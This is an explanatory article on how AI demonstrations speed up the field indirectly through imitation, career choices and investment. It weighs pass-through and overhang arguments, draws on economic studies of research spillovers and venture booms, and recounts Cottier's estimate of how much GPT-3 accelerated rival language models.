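# Indirect acceleration of AI through publicity, imitation and investment

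## What indirect acceleration is and the three channels it works through

**Indirect acceleration** of artificial intelligence (AI) is progress that comes sooner because a result changed what other people do, rather than because of the result's technical content. Suppose a laboratory shows that its system can do something new. An undecided rival then starts a similar project, a doctoral student switches to a related thesis topic, and an investment fund backs a start-up that promises to do the same thing more cheaply. The field may now move faster than it otherwise would, even though the first laboratory has done no further work. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI have argued for years about how large this effect is, because the answer affects what a careful researcher should publish.

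Most of the links in that chain appeared in mathematics in 2025 and 2026. On September 1, 2026, researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The company set an unreleased model to work on all the problems still open, and about 88 hours later the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the effort was "inspired" by the rumours, together with a step change in the model's performance. OpenAI later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million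 Math Mystery*. The two had worked on related equations for nearly a year and had not yet announced anything. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for its effort. In CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of "frenetic competition".

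Mathematicians and investors were also moving into AI mathematics. In spring 2025 the number theorist Ken Ono attended a symposium where 30 mathematicians tested AI models on real research problems. He had thought his position safe for decades, but he came away shaken. By December he had left his university for Axiom Math, a start-up run by his former student Carina Hong, as Newsit's *Κεν Όνο* recounts. Hong had dropped out of a Stanford doctorate to found the company, which raised $200 million in March 2026, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Later that year Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Inc. Russia reported that Axiom's team took up the method and presented an extension to two large classes of number fields nine days after the paper appeared.

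Some of the apparent causal links between these events are wrong. Axiom raised its money months before the Riemann proof, so the proof cannot have attracted it. Nobody has reported which result, if any, led Hong to leave her doctorate. Ono had a further motive, because political pressure on American universities had made a professorship look less secure.

### Direct work, demonstrations and the counterfactual

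**Direct work** is research and engineering that itself makes AI systems more capable; an engineer who finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power is doing direct work. A **demonstration** is a paper, product or public test that shows others what AI can do, such as OpenAI's announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof. One publication can be both. A paper on a new training method hands rivals the method and also tells them that it works, and only the news that it works belongs to indirect acceleration. (*Diffusion*, the spread of models, code, data and ideas from one developer to others, is the neighbouring process, and it does carry technical content.)

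The **counterfactual effect** of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a demonstration prompts a rival to start a project in June that it would otherwise have started in September. The effect of the demonstration is a *time shift* of three months, not the project itself. **Replaceability** is the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing. For example, a laboratory that publishes a result two weeks before three competitors publish the same one is highly replaceable.

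In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI already had the stronger model and would presumably have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumour certainly brought forward another demonstration, but perhaps only by a few weeks or less. It is also unclear whether the attempt made any AI system more capable.

### Imitation, careers and investment

Imitation is the most immediate of the three channels. A research manager considering an ambitious project has to guess whether it can be done at all, and a demonstration by someone else removes that doubt. The manager can then commit people and computers with less fear of wasting them, and engineers who know that a solution exists are slower to give up after the first failures. None of this requires access to the method. Hobbhahn and Räuker note in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, took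 this view of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. EleutherAI held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release came at the moment the paper appeared. It was planning to release a similar model at the time, so it had some reason to want to believe that the damage was already done. Still, the Navier–Stokes episode is a stronger example of the same effect, since OpenAI didn't even have a paper to look at.

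Timing alone is weak evidence of imitation. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers by one of its models, and within days China launched an alliance of eight institutions for AI in mathematics, with plans for a network of over 1,000 scientists. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports the launch and a remark by the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau that China is falling behind the United States in such work. A general sense of American progress may well have motivated the founders, but the October release can hardly have been the cause, because eight institutions do not organise an alliance in less than a week.

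Careers respond more slowly. A student sees a demonstration, concludes that the interesting problems or the jobs have moved, and chooses a different topic, supervisor or employer, but years may pass before that choice adds anything to AI. One reader of Hobbhahn and Räuker's essay expected the most technologically exciting laboratories to attract the most talented junior researchers and so influence what they work on. AI can also push researchers out of their current fields. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. But replaceability applies to people too. If a laboratory has one post and ten good applicants, an eleventh speeds up the field only by being better than whoever would otherwise have got the job.

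Investment depends on expected revenue. When a striking result persuades investors that customers will pay, companies in the field can raise money on better terms. They spend it on computers and salaries. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum essay, takes it as intuitive that more capable models draw more investment. This is probably true, but it doesn't tell us how much of the money is new. A fund that invests this year because of a product launch might have invested next year without it. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed the better measure of how many dollars moved and how far forward in time.

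The channels reinforce one another. Investment pays for the people who do the copying. Axiom, for example, already had its $200 million when the Riemann proof appeared, so it could put a team on it at once. Copies also attract investment, because a second success suggests that the original was no fluke. New companies offer jobs, which makes changing subject less risky for students, and some of those students go on to work on the next round of copies. This loop could greatly amplify a small push, or it could stop after one round.

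### Whether faster is worse

Indirect acceleration is a problem only if it is bad for AI to arrive sooner. The usual argument that it is bad is that people need time to prepare. Karnofsky (2023), in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, observed that alignment research (on getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), safety standards and security against theft were all at a very early stage, and hoped that public understanding of the risks would grow with time. He also feared that too much money, too fast, would bring in incautious companies. He advised laboratories that the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers they put out, the better, though he called this his best guess and did not think the matter clear-cut.

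Policymakers also need time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of "extreme planning challenges" for them if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier, because decades of progress could then happen in years.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if companies go at full speed through an 18-month period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. The figure falls to 40% under a regime of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. The slower path also includes safety checks, so speed alone does not explain the difference. The figures concern the pace of development during that final period, whereas a demonstration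 made years earlier mainly affects when the period begins, so a person could accept both percentages and still think that a few weeks' shift in the starting date matters little.

There are respectable arguments in favor of acceleration, some of which Karnofsky himself gives. Someone content with today's balance of power between countries might prefer powerful AI to arrive before that balance gets worse. If it arrives later, there will also be more computing power in the world, and perhaps a more abrupt change (the *overhang* argument). Others add that advanced AI could help with humanity's remaining problems, including other threats to its survival, so delay also harms people. Seeing what AI can do may also lead the public to take the risks more seriously. Karnofsky doubted this, because he thought the lesson people most easily draw from hype is that AI is powerful and that they, or people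 like them, should be the ones to build it.

### Safety researchers and their own publications

The concern developed among safety researchers, who worried about the effects of their own work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the theory of alignment, decided to keep its results private by default because they might speed up other people's work. Anthropic took a related position in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, and it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrations "even without publication". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and begun to deploy it only when the gap to the best public models had narrowed. This worry is about demonstrations themselves, since a company can release a product and keep its method secret.

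Some AI safety researchers suspect that their work has sped up the whole AI industry, even though their field is small. Hobbhahn and Räuker's keyword search for 2021 found 533 papers on safety, compared with some 35,000 on AI in general. But papers differ enormously in influence, and one line of safety research, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became commercially important. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Christiano had worked on it as a first step towards controlling stronger systems, and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the method deserved much of the credit for ChatGPT's success, and hence much of the blame for a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that others would have built something equally good, and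 called replaceability "a huge correction term". *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023) rejected that defence because, if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

Companies have since gained other motives for secrecy. From around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish, partly for fear of helping competitors, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that it worries about acceleration. The worry does persist, though. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists accelerating others as one reason Anthropic might have for not releasing an internal model.

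Much of this dispute conflates three questions: whether a result had an effect, whether the effect would have happened anyway, and whether it was bad. Habryka's point that ChatGPT drew money into AI addresses only the first question, and Christiano was willing to grant much of it. They disagreed about how much would have happened regardless. Replaceability has no bearing on whether acceleration is good. As a DeepMind researcher commented on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the fact that others will soon do the same work shows at most that the harm is small, and gives nobody a reason to do it. A large effect is also not a large harm if getting AI sooner is no worse than getting it later. Habryka's main worry was only partly about timing, because he feared that more companies in the race would make regulation harder.

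Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch would affect "acceleration risk", its term for falling safety standards, the spread of bad norms and the earlier arrival of advanced AI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecasters expected that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it less than GPT-3. OpenAI could launch GPT-4 only once, so these predictions can't be checked.

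Other evidence comes from theoretical models of how one discovery hastens the next, histories of particular imitations, and statistics on venture capital and new companies. Researchers have also examined publication records, interviewed people who changed career, run surveys, and made rough numerical estimates of the whole effect. These methods fail in different ways, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the demonstration, so each method needs a substitute, such as a trend line, a comparison group or people's memories of what they had planned to do.

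## What theory says about how far a demonstration speeds later progress

Suppose a product launch prompts a rival to start a project six months early. It doesn't follow that AI powerful enough to transform society will also arrive six months early, since that may require chips that nobody has manufactured yet and engineers who are still students. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

*time gained = time shift × pass-through*

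Here the time shift is the rival's six months. **Pass-through** is the share of that shift that carries over to the arrival of much more powerful AI. With a pass-through of 0.5, the six months become three, and with 0.1 they become about two and a half weeks. The formula is only illustrative. Much of the theoretical dispute about indirect acceleration is about the size of pass-through, which nobody has measured.

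Money needs a formula of its own, because an investor adds to the field's spending and doesn't move any particular date. Let the rate of progress vary with investment raised to some power *a*. If *a* is 1, doubling the money doubles the speed. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the money makes the field only about 41% faster. Now let a demonstration raise investment by a small fraction *x* for *D* years. Progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + *x*)^*a*, which is close to 1 + *a·x* when *x* is small, so the field gains approximately

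*a · x · D* years.

Take *a* = 0.5, a rise in investment of 3.5% (roughly the size that Christiano and Habryka discussed for ChatGPT) and a duration of one year. The gain is 0.5 × 0.035 × 1 = 0.0175 years, or about six days. This too is an illustration, and the answer changes a good deal with *a* and *D*, even for the same 3.5%:

| Duration of the rise | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
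| 1 year | 3 days | 6 days | 13 days |
| 3 years | 10 days | 19 days | 38 days |
| 10 years | 32 days | 64 days | 128 days |

*D* accounts for replaceability, so it is one if a fund would have made the same investment a year later anyway. The effect may last longer in some cases. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) explains that pension funds and endowments decide how much to commit to venture capital largely by looking at past returns, and that venture funds then spend the commitments over three to five years. One exciting year can therefore affect spending for several more.

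The value of *a* is probably below one, because extra money partly bids up prices. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) showed this for American government research spending. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists hardly responds to pay in the short run, so a significant fraction of any increase ends up as higher wages for the same people. AI companies also spend heavily on chips, and chip factories take time to expand too. The value should be higher over a decade than over a year, since high wages attract students and high chip prices attract investment in new factories.

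### Why pass-through is usually below one

In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano found it very plausible that making AI look a year better today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, a pass-through of one half. Investors raise their budgets gradually, chipmakers improve their chips, people train for the field, and companies turn models into products. A success elsewhere may speed up all of these, but a student still can't gain four years of experience in one. Christiano also guessed that AI research accounts for less than 30% of progress toward powerful AI, once better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce are counted.

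Pass-through equals the field's speed today divided by its speed when powerful AI arrives. Suppose more chips and staff will have doubled the field's speed by then. A demonstration that adds a year's worth of progress at today's speed then saves only six months, because the faster field would have done the same work in six months, so pass-through is 0.5. If the field ends up five times as fast, pass-through is 0.2. The money formula needs the same correction, so with a doubling of speed, the six days in the example above would become three. The correction applies only to the part of the speed-up that comes from outside sources, such as more chips and staff. Where better AI itself makes the field faster, the demonstration also brings that speed-up forward, and none of the lead is lost.

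The essay Christiano was commenting on takes the opposite view. Progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current approach, and the essay's graph shows a slight rise early on the curve leading to a lethal AI years sooner. Several commenters disputed the graph. If a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year, moving it ahead to the next year's level makes it reach every later level exactly one year early. The rise in the graph looked small only because the curve is so low at that point. One commenter argued that a rise that brings AI in 10 years instead of 15 amounts to five years of progress all at once.

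A defender of the essay answered that the graph was only an intuition pump, and argued that $2 billion of extra investment compounding at 20% a year will be far more than $2 billion after ten years. It will be about $12 billion, but this growth doesn't lengthen the field's lead over where it would otherwise have been if total investment grows at the same rate. If the total starts at $200 billion, the extra money is 1% of it both at the start and after ten years, and investment stays about 20 days ahead throughout.

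If a demonstration puts a field a year ahead, and the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has already got, the field stays a year ahead, even if growth is faster than exponential. For the lead to grow, which would mean a pass-through above one, the demonstration must also bring something else forward by more than a year. This might happen if it persuaded investors to pay for chip factories several years earlier than they otherwise would have.

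These calculations assume that AI progress follows a fixed path, which the essay's defenders doubted. They thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 set the field's direction by drawing attention to scaling, the practice of training ever larger general-purpose models. Without them, researchers might now be combining many small specialised networks. A demonstration made when the field could still go in different directions could have a time shift of years and change what kind of AI arrives. This claim is hard to test. It seems much less plausible for a demonstration today, when the large companies are all already taking the same approach.

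In the same discussion, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of technological progress, described unpublished work on whether large advances speed up or slow down what follows. The work compared two models of technological progress. In one, progress follows an underlying trend that depends only on time, so an unusually early advance has no effect on what comes later and pass-through is zero. In the other, there is no trend, and advances come at random and accumulate, so a large one means every later level is reached sooner. In the group's data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to reduce the later rate of progress in percentage terms. This is only weak evidence against Christiano's view, because the dataset was small, the researchers had done no rigorous statistics, and they had mostly looked at technologies whose growth was not slowing down.

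### The overhang argument

Christiano was confident that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, whatever the exact size of the effect. One reason is that easy gains run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples from AI: researchers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. They can't repeat either gain, and each further improvement takes more effort.

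An **overhang** is a stock of unused resources, such as cheap computing power, idle money or known methods. If it builds up, somebody may use it all at once and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. According to the overhang argument, a demonstration that gets people to use up easy gains today leaves fewer for later, so progress would be slower and smoother by the time AI becomes dangerous. Safety researchers would then have more time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

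Christiano compared the time lost now with the time regained later. Suppose acceleration takes one year from the world now but gives back half a year near the end. If a year near the end is worth two years now, the gain and the loss cancel. More generally, if a late year is worth *v* early ones, acceleration breaks even when pass-through, the share of the lost time that is not regained, equals 1 − 1/*v*. This is 0.5 if late years are worth twice as much, and 0.9 if they are worth ten times as much. If late years are worth no more than early ones, acceleration is at best neutral.

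The value of *v* therefore matters as much as pass-through. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller. Even so, he guessed that faster progress had switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that the world would have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. He said he might later change his mind about faster progress in 2023 if really good safety work turned out to begin only with more capable systems.

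Another commenter listed three conditions under which closing an overhang is clearly beneficial. First, it must be nearly certain that somebody would close it eventually. Second, closing it must not affect later capabilities, so impressive demos can't lead anyone to spend more money earlier, and nobody can gain new insights from having had the better systems for longer. Third, closing the overhang must not be the last step needed to reach powerful AI. He illustrated the ideal case with an imaginary button that instantly completes half of the remaining research and then halts the field until it is back on schedule. Real demonstrations don't come with a halt, and their indirect effect is largely that people spend money earlier. The overhang argument therefore applies better to a little-publicized technical improvement than to a famous product.

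One disputed case is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model, knew the trick for some years before it spread, and the delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano doubted almost all of this. He thought that people in the laboratories had often discussed the idea, that it became popular when models grew large enough to benefit, and that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. He thought any effect it did have must have come from delaying investment, so even on his account a trick like this could speed up AI by attracting funding.

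There is little historical evidence for overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs for a technology that had paused for outside reasons, caught up rapidly and returned to its old trend. The search found no good example. The land speed record came closest. It stood still from 1939 to 1947 and advanced little until 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then drivers put jet engines in cars and raised the record rapidly for two years, though not quite back to the old trend. The graph for optical cables has the right shape, but the pause came from the difficulty of making three design changes at once rather than from an outside cause.

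This evidence comes from bans and wars, but two of the suggested explanations also apply to a laboratory that keeps quiet about a result. Emerging technologies depend on hype to attract capital and talent, and when hype fades the talent is slow to return. Pausing a technology also reduces demand for its inputs. Jet engine makers didn't need racing drivers as customers, because few jet engines went into cars, whereas AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips. Less excitement about AI would therefore mean fewer chips and a smaller overhang. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that computing power might keep getting cheaper regardless of a pause. It probably would, but more slowly.

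### Whether another bottleneck will hold

In 2026, Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticised the overhang argument on different grounds in *What just happened?* He complains that people concerned with safety used it to defend speeding up whichever input they favoured, assuming that some other constraint would keep the overall pace down. He calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps". Some defended faster research, others larger budgets, and others easier visas for AI researchers. If they all succeed, hardly any constraint remains. Ngo recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

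A small example tests both positions. Suppose powerful AI requires new methods and a certain stock of chips. The methods will be ready in eight years and the chips in ten, so safety researchers get two late years in which they can study the finished methods on weaker hardware. A demonstration then brings the methods forward by a year. Count a late year as worth two early ones, as in Christiano's sum:

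| | Methods ready | Chips ready | Early years | Late years | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | year 8 | year 10 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Chips unaffected | year 7 | year 10 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| Chips half a year early | year 7 | year 9.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Chips a year early | year 7 | year 9 | 7 | 2 | 11 |

Whether the demonstration helps depends entirely on when the chips arrive, which the overhang argument usually takes as fixed. If they arrive on schedule, the argument is right that pass-through is zero and the demonstration helps. If excitement about the methods also brings the chips forward by half a year, the benefit disappears, and if it brings them forward by a year, the demonstration does harm.

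Ngo also objects to what happens when several people reason this way at once. Suppose instead that methods and chips would both be ready in year ten. A researcher who brings the methods forward by a year correctly observes that AI still has to wait for the chips, and so calculates an effect of zero. An investor who brings the chips forward by a year reaches the same answer, because AI still has to wait for the methods. Together they have brought AI forward by a year.

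The trap exists only if AI needs both better methods and more chips, and neither can substitute for the other. If better methods could make up for missing chips, advancing either one would speed up AI by itself, and each person would see the harm when weighing their own actions. But the overhang argument would also fail, because a shortage of chips would no longer hold back progress.

Economists have tried to find out which case applies to AI, so far without success. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and computing power as possible bottlenecks, with computing power needed for experiments, for running AI systems that do research, and for training. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. In its baseline model the two are good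 substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the estimated substitutability is about zero, meaning that extra labour is almost useless without extra computing power. The paper's data on research computing and wages are limited and cannot settle which model is right.

Computing power and software improved together, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that apparent gains from better software may really be due to more computing power. Researchers might also work around a shortage of computing power, for example by drawing better conclusions from small experiments.

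Ngo thinks that chips were the best remaining candidate for a constraint, but that they no longer look like a reliable one. AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. He also points out that many people who worried about a hardware overhang now take seriously a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own software at an accelerating rate without needing more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* states the condition for this. Better AI must add to research capacity faster than ideas get harder to find, after allowing for duplicated effort and for tasks that only humans can do. If the condition holds, earlier work doesn't slow down later progress, and the extra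 late years in the table don't occur. Ngo doesn't expect a software-only singularity, but he argues that nobody can consistently expect one and also rely on chips to limit the pace.

He is persuasive about the danger of treating other inputs as fixed. The spending figures are less conclusive, because they show how readily capital moves, not how quickly factories can respond to it. For a typical demonstration, pass-through would be near zero only if nobody who supplies chips, staff or money took any notice, and near one only if all of them responded as fast as the researchers do. An intermediate value is much more plausible, but theory doesn't determine what it is.

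### Knowledge spillovers between firms

A firm can gain by learning from other firms' research, but it can also lose customers when competitors use their own research to win them. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* by using the fact that some firms resemble each other in their technology and others in the markets they serve. They also used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to new discoveries. They found that the gains from learning outweighed the losses from competition, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

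Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended earlier data to 2015 and nearly tripled the number of firms. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 57.7% to society, compared with 13.6% to the firm itself, so the firm captures less than a quarter of the value. Spillovers also seemed to increase during the boom of 1995 to 2004.

These numbers measure economic value and include technical knowledge that firms learn from each other, which belongs to diffusion, so they can't serve as estimates of indirect acceleration. Still, they make it plausible that a laboratory's effect on others could be larger than its own progress. Bloom and colleagues also found that small firms generate less value for others because they tend to work in technological niches. If news spreads the way knowledge does, a demonstration from a frontier developer, whose rivals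 are all working on similar systems, should matter more than an equally good one from a developer in a niche.

The closest thing to imitation in this research is the effect of other firms' research on a firm's own budget. Lucking and colleagues found that when firms with similar technology had accumulated 10% more research, a firm's own research spending was 12.5% higher as a share of its sales. For competitors in the same markets, the figure was 5.4%. Much of this pattern more likely arises because a promising new technology leads all the firms near it to spend more at the same time. If the 12.5% came purely from firms responding to one another, each increase would prompt an even larger one, and research spending would grow without limit.

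Rivalry can also reduce output. In the newer data, though not in the original study, firms obtained fewer patents when their competitors did more research. A race may therefore raise spending more than progress, which is another reason to expect *a* to be below one.

### Investment booms and crashes

A boom also changes the kinds of ideas investors are willing to fund, which the money formula leaves out. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. A start-up's chance of failure rose from 20% if it was first funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile of activity) to 35% if it was first funded in a fairly busy one (the 75th percentile). But among the start-ups that went public, those first funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more, and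 had more patents and more citations to them. Investors in busy times were apparently backing riskier ideas and not simply worse ones.

To rule out the possibility that booms merely coincide with the arrival of risky new technologies, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at money that had flowed more than a year earlier into buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Pension funds and endowments tend to give to buyout and venture funds together, so some venture money reaches start-ups for reasons unrelated to new technology. The pattern was even stronger for this investment, which suggests that the availability of money changes what investors choose to fund. This could matter more for a field's rate of progress than the average return does, because one breakthrough can outweigh many bankruptcies.

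Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf offer a theoretical explanation for why investors behave like this. A young company with a novel technology needs several rounds of funding before it earns anything, so its first backers have to guess whether anyone will fund the later rounds. If they expect money to be scarce, they choose safer companies. If they expect plenty, they are freer to experiment, and extremely novel technologies may need an overheated market to survive their early years. A famous demonstration could help such technologies, even if it added no money itself, by convincing each investor that the others will still be interested in two years.

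Excitement can also slow a field down. Some of the money only raises prices. Janeway and colleagues review research in which a doubling of commitments to venture funds raised start-up valuations by 7% to 20%. Other money goes to the wrong places. As very large investments in mature start-ups became common after 2014, the number of start-ups receiving early funding fell, and it fell most in the industries where the large investments were concentrated. A possible explanation is that a few late investors with huge sums each pick a favourite, and early investors then crowd into the same favourites instead of trying many approaches. If the favoured approach later stalls, the field has fewer alternatives.

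After the internet bubble burst, venture firms that had invested heavily in information technology became more likely to cut off their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. In a slump, investors also turn to companies that will soon cover their own costs, and these are seldom the most ambitious ones. According to a study of 58 technologies over 150 years, described in the same review, speculative bubbles need uncertainty about what the technology is worth, members of the public who can invest, and a story that aligns their beliefs. A striking demonstration can help create such a story.

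The power *a* can be used to estimate roughly how much progress is lost when a boom is followed by a slump. If a field receives 50% more money than usual in one year and 50% less in the next, its total spending is normal, but with *a* = 0.5 it makes only 1.93 years of normal progress in two years, a loss of about 25 days. If the slump lasts two years, the loss is more than four months. The loss is smaller than this estimate where the boom leaves behind useful things such as data centres, which keep running after investors leave. Losing experienced people makes it larger, because money can return to a field within months but they may never return.

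## Case histories of imitation from GPT-3 to recent models and products

The formulas in the previous section need a time shift as an input. The most thorough attempt to estimate one concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, spent about 500 hours in 2022 on *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which traces how other developers came to have similar models. Nobody has studied a later case in the same depth, but enough is known about OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and recent coding agents to compare them with GPT-3.

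A rival can copy an idea by learning that something works and then finding its own way to do it. It can copy a method by using the original developer's published details, code or data. It can also collect a model's answers and train another model to give similar ones, which researchers usually call *distillation*. Only copying the idea counts as indirect acceleration, while copying the method and distillation are diffusion.

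### Cottier's study of GPT-3

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it resembled GPT-3 in design, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3 itself and two that didn't meet the definition (the Chinese model PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B). He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He put numbers on his judgments wherever he could, but warned that many of the resulting ranges spanned a factor of ten.

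He looked for four routes by which a developer might obtain such a model:

- *Open publication*: the original developer releases the model itself.
- *Replication*: somebody trains a model of identical design from scratch and comes within 2% of the original on the same tests.
- *Incremental research*: somebody makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model.
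- *Multiple discovery*: two developers reach the same result independently.

He left out theft and leaks, having come across no case of either.

Nearly all the early imitators of GPT-3 built on it incrementally rather than copying it exactly. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that other developers had built this way by May 2022, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. He guessed that developers prefer improving on a result to repeating it because a novel model gets more attention and is easier to publish. Counting only exact copies would therefore miss most of the imitation.

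By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, but it didn't announce Gopher for another year. The first comparable model to be announced was HyperClova, from the South Korean company Naver, in May 2021. An open replication took much longer. Meta released OPT-175B to approved researchers in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It barely passed Cottier's test, with accuracy about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. Several readers told Cottier that it was much worse in practice, and he came to agree, writing that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. The 23-month figure therefore underestimates how long it took to produce an open model as good as GPT-3 in practice.

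Cottier estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and Meta $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the estimated totals were about $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. Most of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and Meta also reported keeping its chips busier. This sevenfold fall in cost over two years makes the first developer more replaceable, because companies that could not have justified the original expense can afford to train a similar model later.

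### How many months GPT-3 gained

To judge what GPT-3 had changed, Cottier first estimated, in three ways, when people in the field would otherwise have expected a model like it. The first extended the trend in the computing power used to train notable models. Depending on which models he included, the trend reached GPT-3's level between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3 appeared, with a weighted average of about 25 months. The second allowed for the most ambitious models, which often used about ten times as much computing power as the trend, and it put GPT-3 only two months early. For the third, he relied on a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory and who thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year sooner.

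| Method | Months early | Weight | Contribution in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computing power | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the same trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Total | | 100% | 10.9 |

Cottier's estimate was therefore 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17. The first method contributes more than two thirds of that estimate. He suspected that it put the expected date too late, because it tracks typical notable models and GPT-3 was unusually expensive. The other two methods alone would give about five months. He also noted that the interval should probably be wider, since the first two methods use the same data.

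A model's early arrival doesn't necessarily change other companies' plans. Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and lowered the figure because interest in such models had been growing at the top companies since 2018, and because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 had been impressive as engineering but not surprising. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had been planning.

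Nobody announced a comparable model for a year after the paper, although a project of this kind takes well under a year. This suggests that most of the projects began only after GPT-3 came out, which is evidence for a sizeable effect. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher and the last author of the Gopher paper, gave an account that points the other way. He moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and he told Cottier that the people behind Gopher began scaling up language models soon afterwards. They wanted the models for safety research, to try out alignment methods that depend on communication. GPT-3 only "did add an organizational push". This account fits well with a shift of a few months at DeepMind, but it is hard to reconcile with a shift of eighteen months because the team was already at work.

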